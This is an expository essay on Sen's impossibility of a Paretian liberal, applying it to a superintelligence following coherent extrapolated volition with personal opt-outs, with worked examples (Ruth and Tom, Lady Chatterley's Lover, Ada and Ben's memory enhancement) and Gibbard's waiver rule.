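# Sen's impossibility of a Paretian liberal and AI that acts on idealized preferences

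## Protected choices, unanimous preference and idealized preferences

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences, votes or judgments into a single collective result. One of its best-known theorems is the liberal paradox, which the economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). It shows that no rule for combining people's rankings can always follow unanimous preference and also guarantee at least two people control over one private matter each.

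One proposal is that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, should act on what people would want if they were better informed and more reflective. Someone might accept this only with a guarantee that, in certain private matters, each person can refuse what the AI would otherwise do. The proposal and the guarantee look much like the two conditions that Sen proved incompatible. How close the likeness is depends on definitions from both economics and writing about AI.

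### Social states, rankings and profiles

A social state is a complete description of how things could be, including everyone's private matters, so it is much more detailed than an option on a ballot paper. Two social states can differ only in one trivial respect, such as the position in which one person sleeps.

The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced the standard way of reasoning about such states in 1951. Each person ranks the states, and either strictly prefers one of any two or is indifferent between them. Someone who likes the first state at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, also likes the first at least as much as the third. A profile is a list of rankings, one for each person.

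Suppose that a society consists of Ruth and Tom, and that the only open matter is whether each of them sleeps on the back or on the belly. There are four social states:

- *w*: both sleep on their backs
- *x*: Ruth sleeps on her back, Tom on his belly
- *y*: Ruth sleeps on her belly, Tom on his back
- *z*: both sleep on their bellies

Ruth cares most about her own position and wants to sleep on her back. She also thinks Tom would do better on his back, so her ranking from best to worst is *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*. Tom wants to sleep on his belly and does not mind how Ruth sleeps, so he ranks *x* and *z* equal first and *w* and *y* equal last. Together their rankings form one of 5,625 possible profiles, since each person can rank four states in 75 ways when ties are allowed.

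A combining rule turns each profile into one combined ranking of the social states. Majority comparison is a rule that puts one state above another if more people prefer it. Copying Ruth's ranking every time is also a rule, and so is a fixed ranking that ignores both people's preferences. Arrow wanted a rule that works for every logically possible profile, a requirement called unrestricted domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that he wanted this because people choose the rule before they know what everyone's tastes and values will be. When they do know something in advance, the requirement can be pointless. If several people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, the rule doesn't need to handle a person who wants a smaller one. The designers of a superintelligence would lack this kind of knowledge, since they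 would have to settle how it treats preferences before anyone had worked out what those preferences are.

Some rules fail on some profiles. Three friends are choosing a holiday. The first ranks the sea above the mountains above the city, the second the mountains above the city above the sea, and the third the city above the sea above the mountains. Two of the three prefer the sea to the mountains, two prefer the mountains to the city, and two prefer the city to the sea. The majority ranking therefore runs in a circle, called a cycle, in which every option loses to another. A rule that yields a cycle gives no guidance about which of its options to choose.

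A ranking also omits how strongly a person prefers one state to another. Arrow left this out on purpose, because he thought there was no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

### Unanimous preference

The weak Pareto condition requires a combining rule to rank one social state above another if everyone strictly prefers it. Ruth and Tom both strictly prefer *x* to *y*, so the combined ranking must put *x* above *y*. The condition does not apply to the other five pairs of states, because on each of them Ruth and Tom disagree or Tom is indifferent.

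The Pareto principle looks undemanding mostly because a single dissenter, or a single indifferent person, stops it from applying. Majority comparison and many familiar voting methods satisfy it. Some rules that violate it are very odd, such as a fixed ranking that ignores everybody or a rule that always reverses one chosen person's ranking. Arrow thought it "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

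The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses a duel to illustrate a familiar kind of exception to the Pareto condition. Two men both prefer fighting to not fighting, because each overestimates his own chance of winning. Their preferences agree, but the beliefs behind them cannot both be right, and it is hard to see why anyone else should give weight to such an agreement. The problem comes from uncertainty, since "they fight" does not specify who dies and so does not fully describe a social state. The condition is more plausible when people are comparing complete outcomes and know what they are comparing.

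### Private matters

Sen began from the common complaint that majority decision is illiberal. If you prefer pink walls to white, society should let you have them, even if most of your neighbours prefer white. Whether you sleep on your back or your belly is likewise your own affair, whatever the majority prefers. A person's protected sphere consists of private matters like these, in which that person's own choice or preference is guaranteed to settle the result.

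Sen expressed the guarantee in terms of rankings. A person is decisive over two social states if the combined ranking always follows that person's strict preference between them, whatever the others want. Ruth should be decisive over any two states that differ only in how Ruth sleeps, and Tom over any two that differ only in how Tom sleeps. Together with weak Pareto, this settles nearly every comparison in the example.

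| Pair | Ruth prefers | Tom prefers | What settles the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* or *x* | *w* | *x* | Tom is decisive: *x* |
| *w* or *y* | *w* | indifferent | Ruth is decisive: *w* |
| *w* or *z* | *w* | *z* | nothing so far |
| *x* or *y* | *x* | *x* | weak Pareto: *x* |
| *x* or *z* | *x* | indifferent | Ruth is decisive: *x* |
| *y* or *z* | *y* | *z* | Tom is decisive: *z* |

The first and last rows show how the guarantee works. Ruth would rather Tom slept on his back, but Tom's own preference overrides hers. Hers is a meddlesome preference, meaning one about what happens in someone else's protected sphere. The six rows are also consistent with each other. State *x* ranks first and *y* last, with *w* and *z* between them in either order. Ruth and Tom each sleep as they like, and the one preference they share also prevails.

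So protected spheres and unanimity are compatible for at least some preference profiles. Sen's theorem shows that no rule can respect both for every profile, even if only two people have protected spheres and each is decisive over a single pair of states.

### What Fred wants

The discussion so far uses people's current preferences, but the proposal about superintelligence starts from preferences that people do not yet have. It comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

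Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred and two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this could tell Fred, open both boxes in front of him, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond to box A. Handing him box A and pointing out that he got what he asked for does not seem to help him at all, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for box A and his *volition* is for box B.

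Yudkowsky describes a harder case than a missing fact. Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says he is doing so because Steve hurts people, but Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that hatred is his real reason, that the rest is rationalization, and that he would be horrified at the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The idealization here not only corrects Fred's information but also removes a desire that he would disown.

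Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, lists three ways to extend a person's mind: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and better understanding of oneself, with some increase in self-control. A person's idealized preferences are what they would prefer after such changes. Nobody has a procedure for computing them. Yudkowsky writes that the AI would take what it knows about Fred's brain, do "something complicated", and produce an estimate. He also distinguishes results by how far they are from the present Fred. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone explained the matter. Other results might make sense to him only after long education, and some might remain incomprehensible to him as he is now.

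Idealization strengthens the case for following unanimous preference. The duellists agree to fight only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. If both knew the true odds, at least one would lose his reason to fight, and they would no longer agree. When people all still prefer one complete social state to another after learning the facts and hearing the arguments, the usual reason for disregarding their preference no longer applies.

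### Coherent extrapolated volition

Knowing one person's idealized preferences is not enough to decide what an AI should do for several billion people. Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which a superintelligence acts on what humanity's idealized preferences agree on. The AI would extrapolate what everyone now alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky included the last condition because people form their views in company, and he did not want to model what each would become in isolation. He meant the procedure as a starting point that could rewrite or replace itself. Arbital adds that builders should try CEV only if they are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal, and probably not with their first advanced AI.

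Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions are "unmuddled and unspread" and strong disagreement does not counter them. A volition is muddled if it contradicts itself, as when a person would not want a banana if given one but would complain if not given one. It is spread if nobody can predict where further reflection would take it. Coherence rises as more people actively agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger feeling or more settled conviction, and it falls as more people actively disagree.

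CEV is therefore not a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a strong and clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might counterbalance a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent. In Arbital's example, a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals could protect them if most other people have no strong wish to hurt them. Yudkowsky also wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create, and he set a lower bar for preventing things than for steering humanity toward a particular future. For example, if our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow, that may not justify filling present lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

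On many matters, people's wishes will not cohere. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, on reflection, would want not to fall victim to an AI that turns the world into paperclips, but people might disagree about pizza toppings forever. The AI should then protect them from the paperclip-maker and leave their pizza alone. CEV is supposed to determine what humanity wants, and humanity wants no particular topping, so an AI that imposed one would not be following CEV. Yudkowsky allows that the extrapolation might find no coherent wish at all, in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

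In the pizza passage, the AI leaves people's dinners alone because people disagree about dinner, not because CEV already contains protected spheres. If almost everyone, on reflection, wanted quite strongly that Tom not eat pineapple, his objection would count as one among billions of volitions, and the AI might well have grounds to act. An opt-out would guarantee Tom the power to refuse what the AI would otherwise do in his protected sphere, however many people were on the other side. Yudkowsky wrote no such guarantee into the starting design and left it to the extrapolated volitions to add one.

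### Where coherence and weak Pareto meet

CEV's test of agreement, coherence, differs from the weak Pareto condition, and each can apply where the other does not. Weak Pareto applies only when everyone prefers one state to another, but those preferences can be faint because rankings don't record strength. Coherence doesn't require everyone to agree, but it does require preferences that are strong, consistent and predictable. If nearly all of humanity firmly wants something and a handful of people mildly object, CEV can act on it but weak Pareto does not apply. If everyone slightly prefers one state but might reverse that preference after another week's thought, weak Pareto applies but CEV has no clear basis for acting.

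Unanimity and coherence coincide when everyone's idealized preference for one state over another is strong, consistent and predictable. Everything that raises coherence is then present, and there is no active disagreement to lower it. Since this is the clearest possible case of coherence, an AI that could bring about either state but chose the one everyone firmly likes less would be ignoring the best evidence that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could supply of what humanity wants. CEV is therefore committed to weak Pareto for firm idealized preferences, but not for faint or unstable ones.

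This restriction gives less protection against Sen's theorem than it may seem. A ranking doesn't show how strongly people hold their preferences, so any profile that causes problems for a combining rule could be one in which everybody holds their preferences firmly. A defender of CEV who thinks idealized people would not hold such preferences has to argue for that separately, because it does not follow from the definition of coherence.

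Two days after drafting the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about coherence belonged to a pleasant society that CEV might create, and doubted that they belonged in the starting procedure. He feared that needing too much compromise would make the first design impossible to improve, and he wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite it entirely. This change lowers the amount of agreement required, so unanimity should still be enough, but it is unknown what a rewritten successor would do with people's agreement.

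An AI that follows CEV under the original rules and also gives everyone an opt-out therefore has two commitments. If everyone's idealized preferences firmly favour one social state over another, it must not bring about the second when it could bring about the first. If two states differ only in one person's protected sphere, that person must be able to choose between them. For Ruth and Tom, the AI could keep both commitments by letting each of them sleep as they please. But its designers would not know people's idealized preferences in advance. Can an AI keep both commitments whatever those preferences are?

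## Sen's theorem: statement, proof and an example with an AI

Sen's theorem implies that no AI can do so if it must also be able to pick a best option from every finite set of options. The proof is short once the conditions are stated exactly.

### The conditions

Let *p* and *q* stand for any two social states, and write *p* > *q* when the combined ranking puts *p* above *q*. Sen considered combining rules with four properties:

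- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a combined ranking for every logically possible profile.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers *p* to *q*, then *p* > *q*.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive, in both directions, over at least one pair of states.
- A best member: every finite set of states contains at least one state that the combined ranking places at least as high as each of the others.

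He proved that no rule has all four.

The last property is weaker than it may seem, because several states can tie for best. For two states, it requires only that the rule rank one above the other or rank them equally. In larger sets it rules out cycles, and an AI that uses a ranking to decide what to do needs the ranking to be at least free of them.

Minimal liberalism is also undemanding. Even in a society of several billion people, it requires only that at least two of them each be decisive over at least one pair of states. If only one person had to be decisive, there would be no conflict, because the rule that always copies Ruth's ranking satisfies weak Pareto, makes Ruth decisive over every pair and never yields a cycle.

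Some critics accepted the proof but rejected this condition. Hillinger and Lapham, for example, argued that liberalism includes no general presumption in favour of a person's free choice once that choice affects other people's welfare. Sen replied in 1971 that people would then be free to read a book or wear a dress only if nobody else objected, and he called the resulting principle an "empty box". Ruth minds how Tom sleeps, so on Hillinger and Lapham's account liberalism would give no reason to defend Tom's choice of sleeping position.

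### Lady Chatterley's Lover

Sen illustrated the theorem with a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel whose British publisher had stood trial for obscenity in 1960. Two men, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd, have views about who should read it. There are three possible states: Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

Prude would most like nobody to read the book. If someone must, he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to its influence. Lewd would hate the book to go unread. He would enjoy reading it, but he would get more enjoyment from the thought of Prude having to read it. From best to worst, Prude therefore ranks the possible readers as nobody, Prude, Lewd; Lewd ranks them as Prude, Lewd, nobody.

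Whether Prude reads a book is Prude's affair, so his preference should decide between "Prude reads it" and "nobody reads it". He prefers that nobody read it, which ranks "nobody" above "Prude". Whether Lewd reads the book is Lewd's affair, and he would rather read it than leave it unread, which ranks "Lewd" above "nobody". But both men would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so weak Pareto ranks "Prude" above "Lewd". The three rankings form a cycle, so no state is best.

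Each man's ranking contains a meddlesome preference, and the cycle depends on both. If Lewd cared only about his own reading, he would put "Lewd reads it" first, and the two men would no longer agree that Prude should be the reader. Lewd would then read the book and Prude would not, which would satisfy both conditions.

### The proof

Call the two protected people Person 1 and Person 2. Their pairs of states may share both states, one state or none. Because the rule must work for every profile, one profile that produces a contradiction or a cycle is enough to prove each case. The table lists such profiles, with states ranked from best to worst. Everyone else ranks the states as Person 2 does.

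| Members in common | Person 1 is decisive over | Person 2 is decisive over | Person 1's ranking | Person 2's ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | *p*, *q* | *p*, *q* | *p*, *q* | *q*, *p* | *p* > *q* and *q* > *p* |
| One | *p*, *q* | *p*, *r* | *p*, *q*, *r* | *q*, *r*, *p* | *p* > *q* > *r* > *p* |
| None | *p*, *q* | *r*, *s* | *s*, *p*, *q*, *r* | *q*, *r*, *s*, *p* | *p* > *q* > *r* > *s* > *p* |

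If both people are decisive over the same two states and disagree about them, the combined ranking must put each state above the other, which is impossible. Careful designers would never give two people decisiveness over the same pair, since two states that differ only in how Ruth sleeps cannot also differ only in how Tom sleeps.

If the pairs share one member, *p*, Person 1's preference for *p* over *q* gives *p* > *q*. Everyone prefers *q* to *r*, so weak Pareto gives *q* > *r*. Person 2 prefers *r* to *p*, which gives *r* > *p*, so none of the three states is best. The *Lady Chatterley's Lover* example has this structure, where *p* is "nobody reads it", *q* is "Prude reads it" and *r* is "Lewd reads it".

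The two pairs can have no state in common when other facts differ between them. For example, *p* and *q* might differ only in how Ruth sleeps, in a town without a bridge, while *r* and *s* differ only in how Tom sleeps, in the same town but with a bridge. Person 1's preference gives *p* > *q*, and Person 2's gives *r* > *s*. Everyone prefers *q* to *r* and *s* to *p*, so weak Pareto gives *q* > *r* and *s* > *p*. Together, these rankings form the cycle *p* > *q* > *r* > *s* > *p*.

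Those last two rankings also appear, with other letters, in *The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2020). Curello and Sinander study a broader kind of protection in which, for certain pairs of states, society may rank the second above the first only with everyone's consent. They work out exactly which sets of such constraints allow an acceptable rule, and the requirements are strict.

Gammie (2008), in *Some classical results in Social Choice Theory*, wrote out the proof in a form that a computer can check step by step. This version has seven cases rather than three because it tracks which member of one pair matches which member of the other. In five of the seven, the two guarantees form part of a cycle and unanimous preference completes it.

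### What the theorem does not assume

Sen's theorem resembles Arrow's better-known impossibility theorem, which concerns rules whose combined rankings are transitive, as each person's own ranking is. In a transitive ranking, if x is at least as high as y and y is at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z. Arrow showed that, with three or more states, such a rule can have an unrestricted domain and satisfy both weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives only if one person's strict preferences always prevail.

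A ranking can violate transitivity and still have best members. Suppose it ties *p* with *q* and *q* with *r*, but puts *p* above *r*. Transitivity would require *p* and *r* to tie, yet *p* is a best member of the three, and every pair has a best member too. Sen pointed out that Arrow's other conditions are compatible if the rule needs only to supply best members. One rule that meets them puts a state above another when at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other, and ties every remaining pair. But this rule ties "nobody reads it" with "Prude reads it", because Prude and Lewd disagree about them, so Prude has no protected choice. Giving up transitivity does not avoid Sen's result, because his proof does not depend on inferring *p* > *r* from *p* > *q* and *q* > *r*. It shows only that each state in the set loses to another.

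Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the combined ranking of two states to depend only on how people rank those two. If a friend moves the city up or down a list of holidays, that should not affect how the group ranks the sea against the mountains. Applying this condition requires two profiles, but Sen's proof uses only one, and decisiveness and unanimity settle every comparison in the proof. The theorem therefore also holds for combining rules that take third options into account.

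The proof uses only one direction of each guarantee. In the three-state cycle, Person 1 needs the power to put *p* above *q*, but not the reverse. Sen therefore proved the theorem for one-way guarantees, provided that the two guarantees do not both raise the same state or both lower the same state. If Person 1 could only put *p* above *q*, and Person 2 could only put *p* above *r*, both powers would raise *p* and could not form part of the same cycle.

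### Choosing without a ranking

An AI has to choose, but perhaps it can do so without a ranking. It could use a choice function, which specifies what to choose from each set of options and need not correspond to any ranking.

Weak Pareto and decisiveness, as stated above, apply only to choices between two states, and a choice function can satisfy both in the *Lady Chatterley's Lover* case. It chooses "nobody" over "Prude", "Lewd" over "nobody", and "Prude" over "Lewd". It can then choose "Prude" from all three, since neither condition applies to sets of three. No ranking could generate these choices, because "Prude" is chosen from the full set but not when "nobody" is the only alternative.

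This solution depends on the wording of the conditions, and Sen's impossibility returns once they cover larger sets of options. The natural restatement is that the AI must not choose *q* when *p* is available if either everyone or a person who is decisive over *p* and *q* strictly prefers *p* to *q*. Prude's preference now excludes "Prude reads it", Lewd's preference excludes "nobody reads it", and their shared preference excludes "Lewd reads it", so the AI has no permissible option.

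The restated conditions are closer to what people want from the original ones. A right not to read a book is worth little if it lapses whenever a third option is available. And if everyone would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, adding a third option gives no one a reason to choose Lewd as the reader.

Ciná and Endriss (2016), in *Proving classical theorems of social choice theory in modal logic*, apply the restated conditions to rules that pick exactly one winner from each profile. Under their definition, a decisive person can stop a state from winning. Someone who prefers pink bedroom walls to white can block the state with white walls, but cannot ensure that the state with pink walls wins, because a third state might win instead. They derive Sen's theorem in a formal logic and describe the theorem as mathematically much simpler than Arrow's. Their version suits an AI that must bring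 about one state, since an opt-out is also a power to block.

Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) had already applied this choice form of the theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Mishra concluded that no democratic version of this training can respect every user's private preferences. The theorem shows only that any such procedure must fail on some possible profile of preferences, which may not be the profile users actually have.

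Mishra's worked example does not produce the conflict. Two raters rank three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not fascist (2), and that its agenda is too complicated for either label (3). The first rater orders them 3, 1, 2 and the second orders them 2, 3, 1. The protected choices put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and the raters share only the preference for 3 over 1, so no output ranks above 2. There would be a cycle only if the second rater's order were 1, 2, 3. It is also hard to see why a statement that a model makes to everybody should count as either rater's private matter.

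### Ada, Ben and a memory enhancement

A better example needs two plainly private matters and two rankings that do form a cycle. Suppose a superintelligence can give Ada and Ben an enhancement that makes a person's memory almost perfect. Whether each person has it falls within that person's own protected sphere. The AI has worked out their idealized preferences over the four possible states, scored for each person from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

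| State | Who has the enhancement | Ada's score | Ben's score | The state loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | only Ada | 3 | 3 | *c* (Ada's sphere) and *d* (Ben's sphere) |
| *b* | only Ben | 2 | 2 | *a* (weak Pareto) |
| *c* | neither | 4 | 1 | *b* (Ben's sphere) |
| *d* | both | 1 | 4 | *b* (Ada's sphere) |

Both rankings are understandable. Ada thinks forgetting helps people forgive each other, so she would like neither of them to have the enhancement, and she dreads a friendship in which both can recall every quarrel word for word. If only one of them can have it, she would rather have it herself, because she trusts herself not to use it against Ben. Ben thinks both of them would gain from it. If only one can have it, he would choose Ada, because she forgets more than he does.

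States *a*, *b* and *c* form a cycle even without *d*. States *c* and *a* differ only in whether Ada has the enhancement, and she prefers *c*, so *c* > *a*. States *b* and *c* differ only in whether Ben has it, and he prefers *b*, so *b* > *c*. Both prefer *a* to *b*, so *a* > *b*. Together these give *c* > *a* > *b* > *c*, which has the same form as the cycle about the novel.

Sen's example has only one copy of the novel, but an AI could enhance both Ada and Ben. Adding this state, *d*, still leaves each of the four states losing to another. States *b* and *d* differ only in whether Ada has the enhancement, and she prefers *b*, so *d* loses to *b*. Adding *d* also creates a second cycle, *b* > *d* > *a* > *b*, because Ben prefers *d* to *a* and those two states differ only in whether he has the enhancement.

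The AI therefore breaks a commitment whatever it does. If it leaves each decision to the person concerned, Ada declines and Ben accepts, which results in *b*, although both prefer *a*. If it brings about *a*, it gives Ada an enhancement she would refuse and withholds one Ben would accept. Doing nothing amounts to choosing *c*, which overrides Ben. A more intelligent AI could not find an acceptable choice either, because none of the four states is acceptable.

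A superintelligence might still discover a fifth state, such as a milder enhancement that Ada and Ben both prefer to the other four and that neither would opt out of. That would solve their problem, but it would not supply a rule for every profile, since other people may have the same sort of conflict with no such state available.

Another suggestion is to add up the scores, in which case *a* wins with 6, ahead of *c* and *d* with 5 each and *b* with 4. These numbers record only the order of each person's preferences, but even if they also measured strength on a common scale, choosing *a* would still override both protected choices. Sen argued in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), that comparing people's gains and losses can help with Arrow's problem but cannot satisfactorily resolve this one. Ada's claim to decide about her own memory rests on the memory being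 hers, and would be no weaker if Ben felt more strongly about it than she did. Unanimity likewise depends on whether everyone prefers the same state, not on how much they prefer it.

Ben's opt-out is unusual because he uses it to refuse to have his memory left as it is. If an opt-out could only block the enhancement, he would never use his, and no state would beat *c*. But Sen's theorem also covers one-way guarantees, such as a power only to block. Suppose instead that Ada's ranking is *b*, *d*, *c*, *a* and Ben's is *a*, *d*, *c*, *b*. Each would now decline the enhancement whatever happened to the other, yet both prefer *d*, where both have it, to *c*, where neither does. Ada's refusal gives *c* > *a*, Ben's gives *a* > *d*, and weak Pareto gives *d* > *c*. State *b* also loses to *c*, because Ben prefers to decline, so each of the four states again loses to another.

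### Why idealizing the rankings is not enough

The theorem does not depend on where the rankings come from. The proof is the same whether they record answers to a questionnaire or what Ada and Ben would prefer after years of study. Replacing actual preferences with idealized ones gives the combining rule a different profile. If that profile has the same structure as their original one, the rule still fails.

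Idealization helps only if it limits which profiles can occur. If more knowledge and fuller reflection could never leave people with rankings like these, the AI would not need a rule with an unrestricted domain, and Sen's theorem would not apply. But idealization would have to exclude every profile in which protected choices and unanimous preferences together leave some set of options without a best member. These profiles include the four-state cycles in which other facts vary and the cases in which people only refuse things. Making such profiles rarer would reduce conflicts, but designers still could not guarantee both commitments in advance.

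Reflection could also create the conflict. Suppose that Ben at first cares only about his own memory. He ranks *b* and *d* equal first, because he has the enhancement in both, and *a* and *c* equal last. Ada, whose ranking is the same as in the table, prefers *a* to *b*, but Ben does not, so weak Pareto does not apply, and the AI can bring about *b* without breaking either commitment. Then Ben learns how much Ada forgets and how much it distresses her. He comes to care more about her memory than about his own, and his ranking becomes *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*. He is now better informed and more considerate, but the AI can no longer keep both commitments.

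## The view that protected choices can be waived or traded

Ada has a right to refuse the memory enhancement, but she does not have to exercise that right. If exercising it would leave her worse off, she might give it up, either on her own or in exchange for something from Ben. Giving up a protected choice is called a waiver. The philosopher Allan Gibbard relied on waivers in an early response to Sen's theorem, *A Pareto-consistent libertarian claim* (1974).

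In one of Allan Gibbard's examples, Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for the judge, who wants whatever she wants. Edwin would most like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. He has a right to stay single, and Angelina and the judge have a right to marry each other. If all three use their rights, Edwin stays single and Angelina marries the judge, although all three would prefer her to marry Edwin. Edwin foresees this, so he proposes to her. He does not seem to have lost any freedom, since he could have stayed single and decided not to.

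### Matching walls

Gibbard first shows that protected choices can conflict even when people agree about nothing. He considers a stronger guarantee than Sen's minimal liberalism, which makes each person decisive over every pair of states that differ only in that person's private matters. The opt-out gives Ada and Ben this guarantee.

Suppose Ruth and Tom are neighbours, and each can have white or yellow bedroom walls. Ruth wants her walls to match Tom's, Tom wants his to differ from hers, and neither cares about anything else. If both bedrooms are white, Tom would rather his were yellow. Once his are yellow, Ruth would rather hers were yellow too. Tom then prefers white, and then Ruth does too, which makes both bedrooms white again. So in each of the four states, one of them would prefer a state that differs only in the colour of their own walls. This cycle doesn't depend on weak Pareto,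 because Ruth and Tom never both prefer the same state to another.

This result affects how far Sen's theorem can support his argument against the Pareto principle. In a 2015 interview with Adler and Weymark, published as *Allan Gibbard* (2021), Gibbard said Sen's argument had always puzzled him. He could not see how a conflict with people's rights discredits anything else if the reasoning behind those rights leads to a contradiction by itself.

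But a modest change to the guarantee removes the contradiction. The guarantee would cover only unconditional preferences, such as a preference for white walls whatever everyone else has. It would not cover Ruth's preference between white and yellow, which depends on Tom's walls. Unconditional preferences cannot form a cycle by themselves. A cycle would require somebody's walls to change colour and eventually change back, with that person preferring the new colour every time, which is impossible if the preference is unconditional.

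Gibbard proved that even this limited guarantee conflicts with weak Pareto on some preference profiles, including Ada and Ben's. Ada prefers not to have the enhancement whether or not Ben has it, and Ben prefers to have it whether or not Ada does. Their rights are consistent with each other, and a conflict arises only when unanimous preferences must also be respected. Gibbard's puzzle about Sen's argument therefore has less force here than in the case of the walls.

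### Gibbard's waiver rule

Gibbard's solution keeps the stronger guarantee but lets people waive it. Say that a person has a claim to *p* over *q* if the two states differ only in that person's private matters and the person prefers *p*. A claim normally rules out *q* whenever *p* is available. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, gives the exact condition under which Gibbard's rule treats the person as waiving it. There must be a chain of available states that starts at *p* and has two properties:

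- Each state in the chain beats the one before it, either because everyone strictly prefers it or because somebody else has a claim to it.
- The chain ends at a state, other than *q* itself, that the person likes no better than *q*.

People waive a claim if insisting on it could lead to a series of moves, all outside their control, that leaves them no better off. Any claim they do not waive still rules out *q*, and weak Pareto applies without exception.

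In state *a* only Ada has the enhancement, in *b* only Ben has it, in *c* neither does, and in *d* both do. Ada ranks the states *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*, and Ben ranks them *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*. Each of them has two claims.

| Claim | What could follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: *c* over *a* | Ben's claim leads from *c* to *b*, which Ada likes less than *a* | Ada waives it |
| Ben: *d* over *a* | Ada's claim leads from *d* to *b*, which Ben likes less than *a* | Ben waives it |
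| Ada: *b* over *d* | Their shared preference leads from *b* to *a*, which Ada prefers to *d* | The claim stands and rules out *d* |
| Ben: *b* over *c* | Their shared preference leads from *b* to *a*, which Ben prefers to *c* | The claim stands and rules out *c* |

In the third row, Ben's claim could then move the outcome from *a* to *d*, but Ada started at *d* and would still have her claim, so under the rule this is not a reason for her to waive it. The same applies to Ben in the fourth row. Weak Pareto rules out *b*, which leaves *a*, the second choice of both. If both had insisted on their claims, each would have got their third choice.

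Gibbard replaces minimal liberalism with a weaker condition and proves that it is compatible with weak Pareto for every profile. Under this condition, Ada is no longer decisive over *a* and *c*, because whether her preference prevails depends on what Ben wants. Gibbard's result therefore does not refute Sen's theorem, which assumes minimal liberalism.

This holds if unanimous preferences and unwaived claims can never form a cycle, because every finite set of states then contains at least one that nothing rules out, and the AI can choose it. Suppose there were a cycle of distinct states, each ruling out the next. At least one step must be a claim, because if every step were a unanimous preference, each person's own ranking would be circular.

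Suppose one of these claims is Ada's, and it rules out *q* in favour of *p*. If we trace the cycle backwards from *p* until we reach *q* or a state that another of Ada's claims rules out, every step rests on unanimity or on other people's claims, so the steps form a chain of the kind the rule describes. Since Ada has not waived her claim, she must prefer every state in the chain, apart from *q* itself, to *q*. If she had several claims in the cycle, she would prefer the state each one rules out to the state her next one rules out, all the way round, which would make her ranking circular. She therefore has only one claim in the cycle, and she likes *q* least of the states in it.

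Ada prefers the state that *q* rules out to *q* itself, so this step cannot be unanimous. It cannot be her claim either, because she has only one. It must be somebody else's claim, and by the same reasoning it rules out the state that this person likes least. The argument repeats at every step, so the whole cycle consists of claims by different people. But then Ada's private matters change once and never change back, so the cycle cannot return to its starting point and therefore cannot exist.

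### How readily people must give up their claims

The rule also avoids the contradiction over the walls, but only by leaving nobody's choice protected. Suppose Ruth's walls are white and Tom's are yellow. Ruth has a claim to yellow walls, but if she used it, Tom would use his own claim to switch to white. Their walls would still not match, which she likes no better than the original mismatch, so she waives her claim. She and Tom waive the other three claims in the same way, so the rule permits all four states. Ruth thus waives her claim because of how Tom would use his, even though he waives that claim too.

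A condition that permits several states leaves open which one to choose, so many rules can satisfy it. Gardner (1980), in *Game-Theoretic Remarks on Gibbard's Libertarian Social Choice Functions*, argued that only one of the rules that meet Gibbard's condition deserves a libertarian's approval.

The economist Jerry Kelly thought Gibbard's rule made people give up too much, because Ruth would have to waive a claim even if insisting on it could leave her no worse off than before. Kelly proposed that people waive a claim only if the chain could end somewhere strictly worse. But Ruth likes both mismatches equally and Tom likes both matches equally, so under Kelly's version they keep all four claims, which together rule out all four states. Suzumura used similar rankings to prove that no combining rule can meet Kelly's condition for every profile, even without weak Pareto.

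Kelly also noticed that Gibbard's test can stop before the person harmed can respond. After Tom repaints, Ruth could repaint to match him again, so the damage to her is not final. Suzumura showed that allowing for such repairs brings the contradiction back. He then tried protecting only people whose preferences about their own affairs are all unconditional, but with three or more people, that version can conflict with unanimous preference. Gibbard's rule thus seems to be consistent only because it makes people give up their claims very readily, including some that a reasonable person would keep.

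### Waivers that nobody gave

Edwin gives up his right by proposing to Angelina, whereas Ada takes no such step, and the rule treats her claim as waived because of how she and Ben rank the options. Suzumura objects with a case about bedroom walls in which two people's rankings have the same form as Ada's and Ben's. One person wants white walls whatever the other has, the second wants yellow walls whatever the first has, and each cares even more about the other's walls. Gibbard's rule gives each of them the colour they unconditionally dislike, which Suzumura finds "rather hard to swallow".

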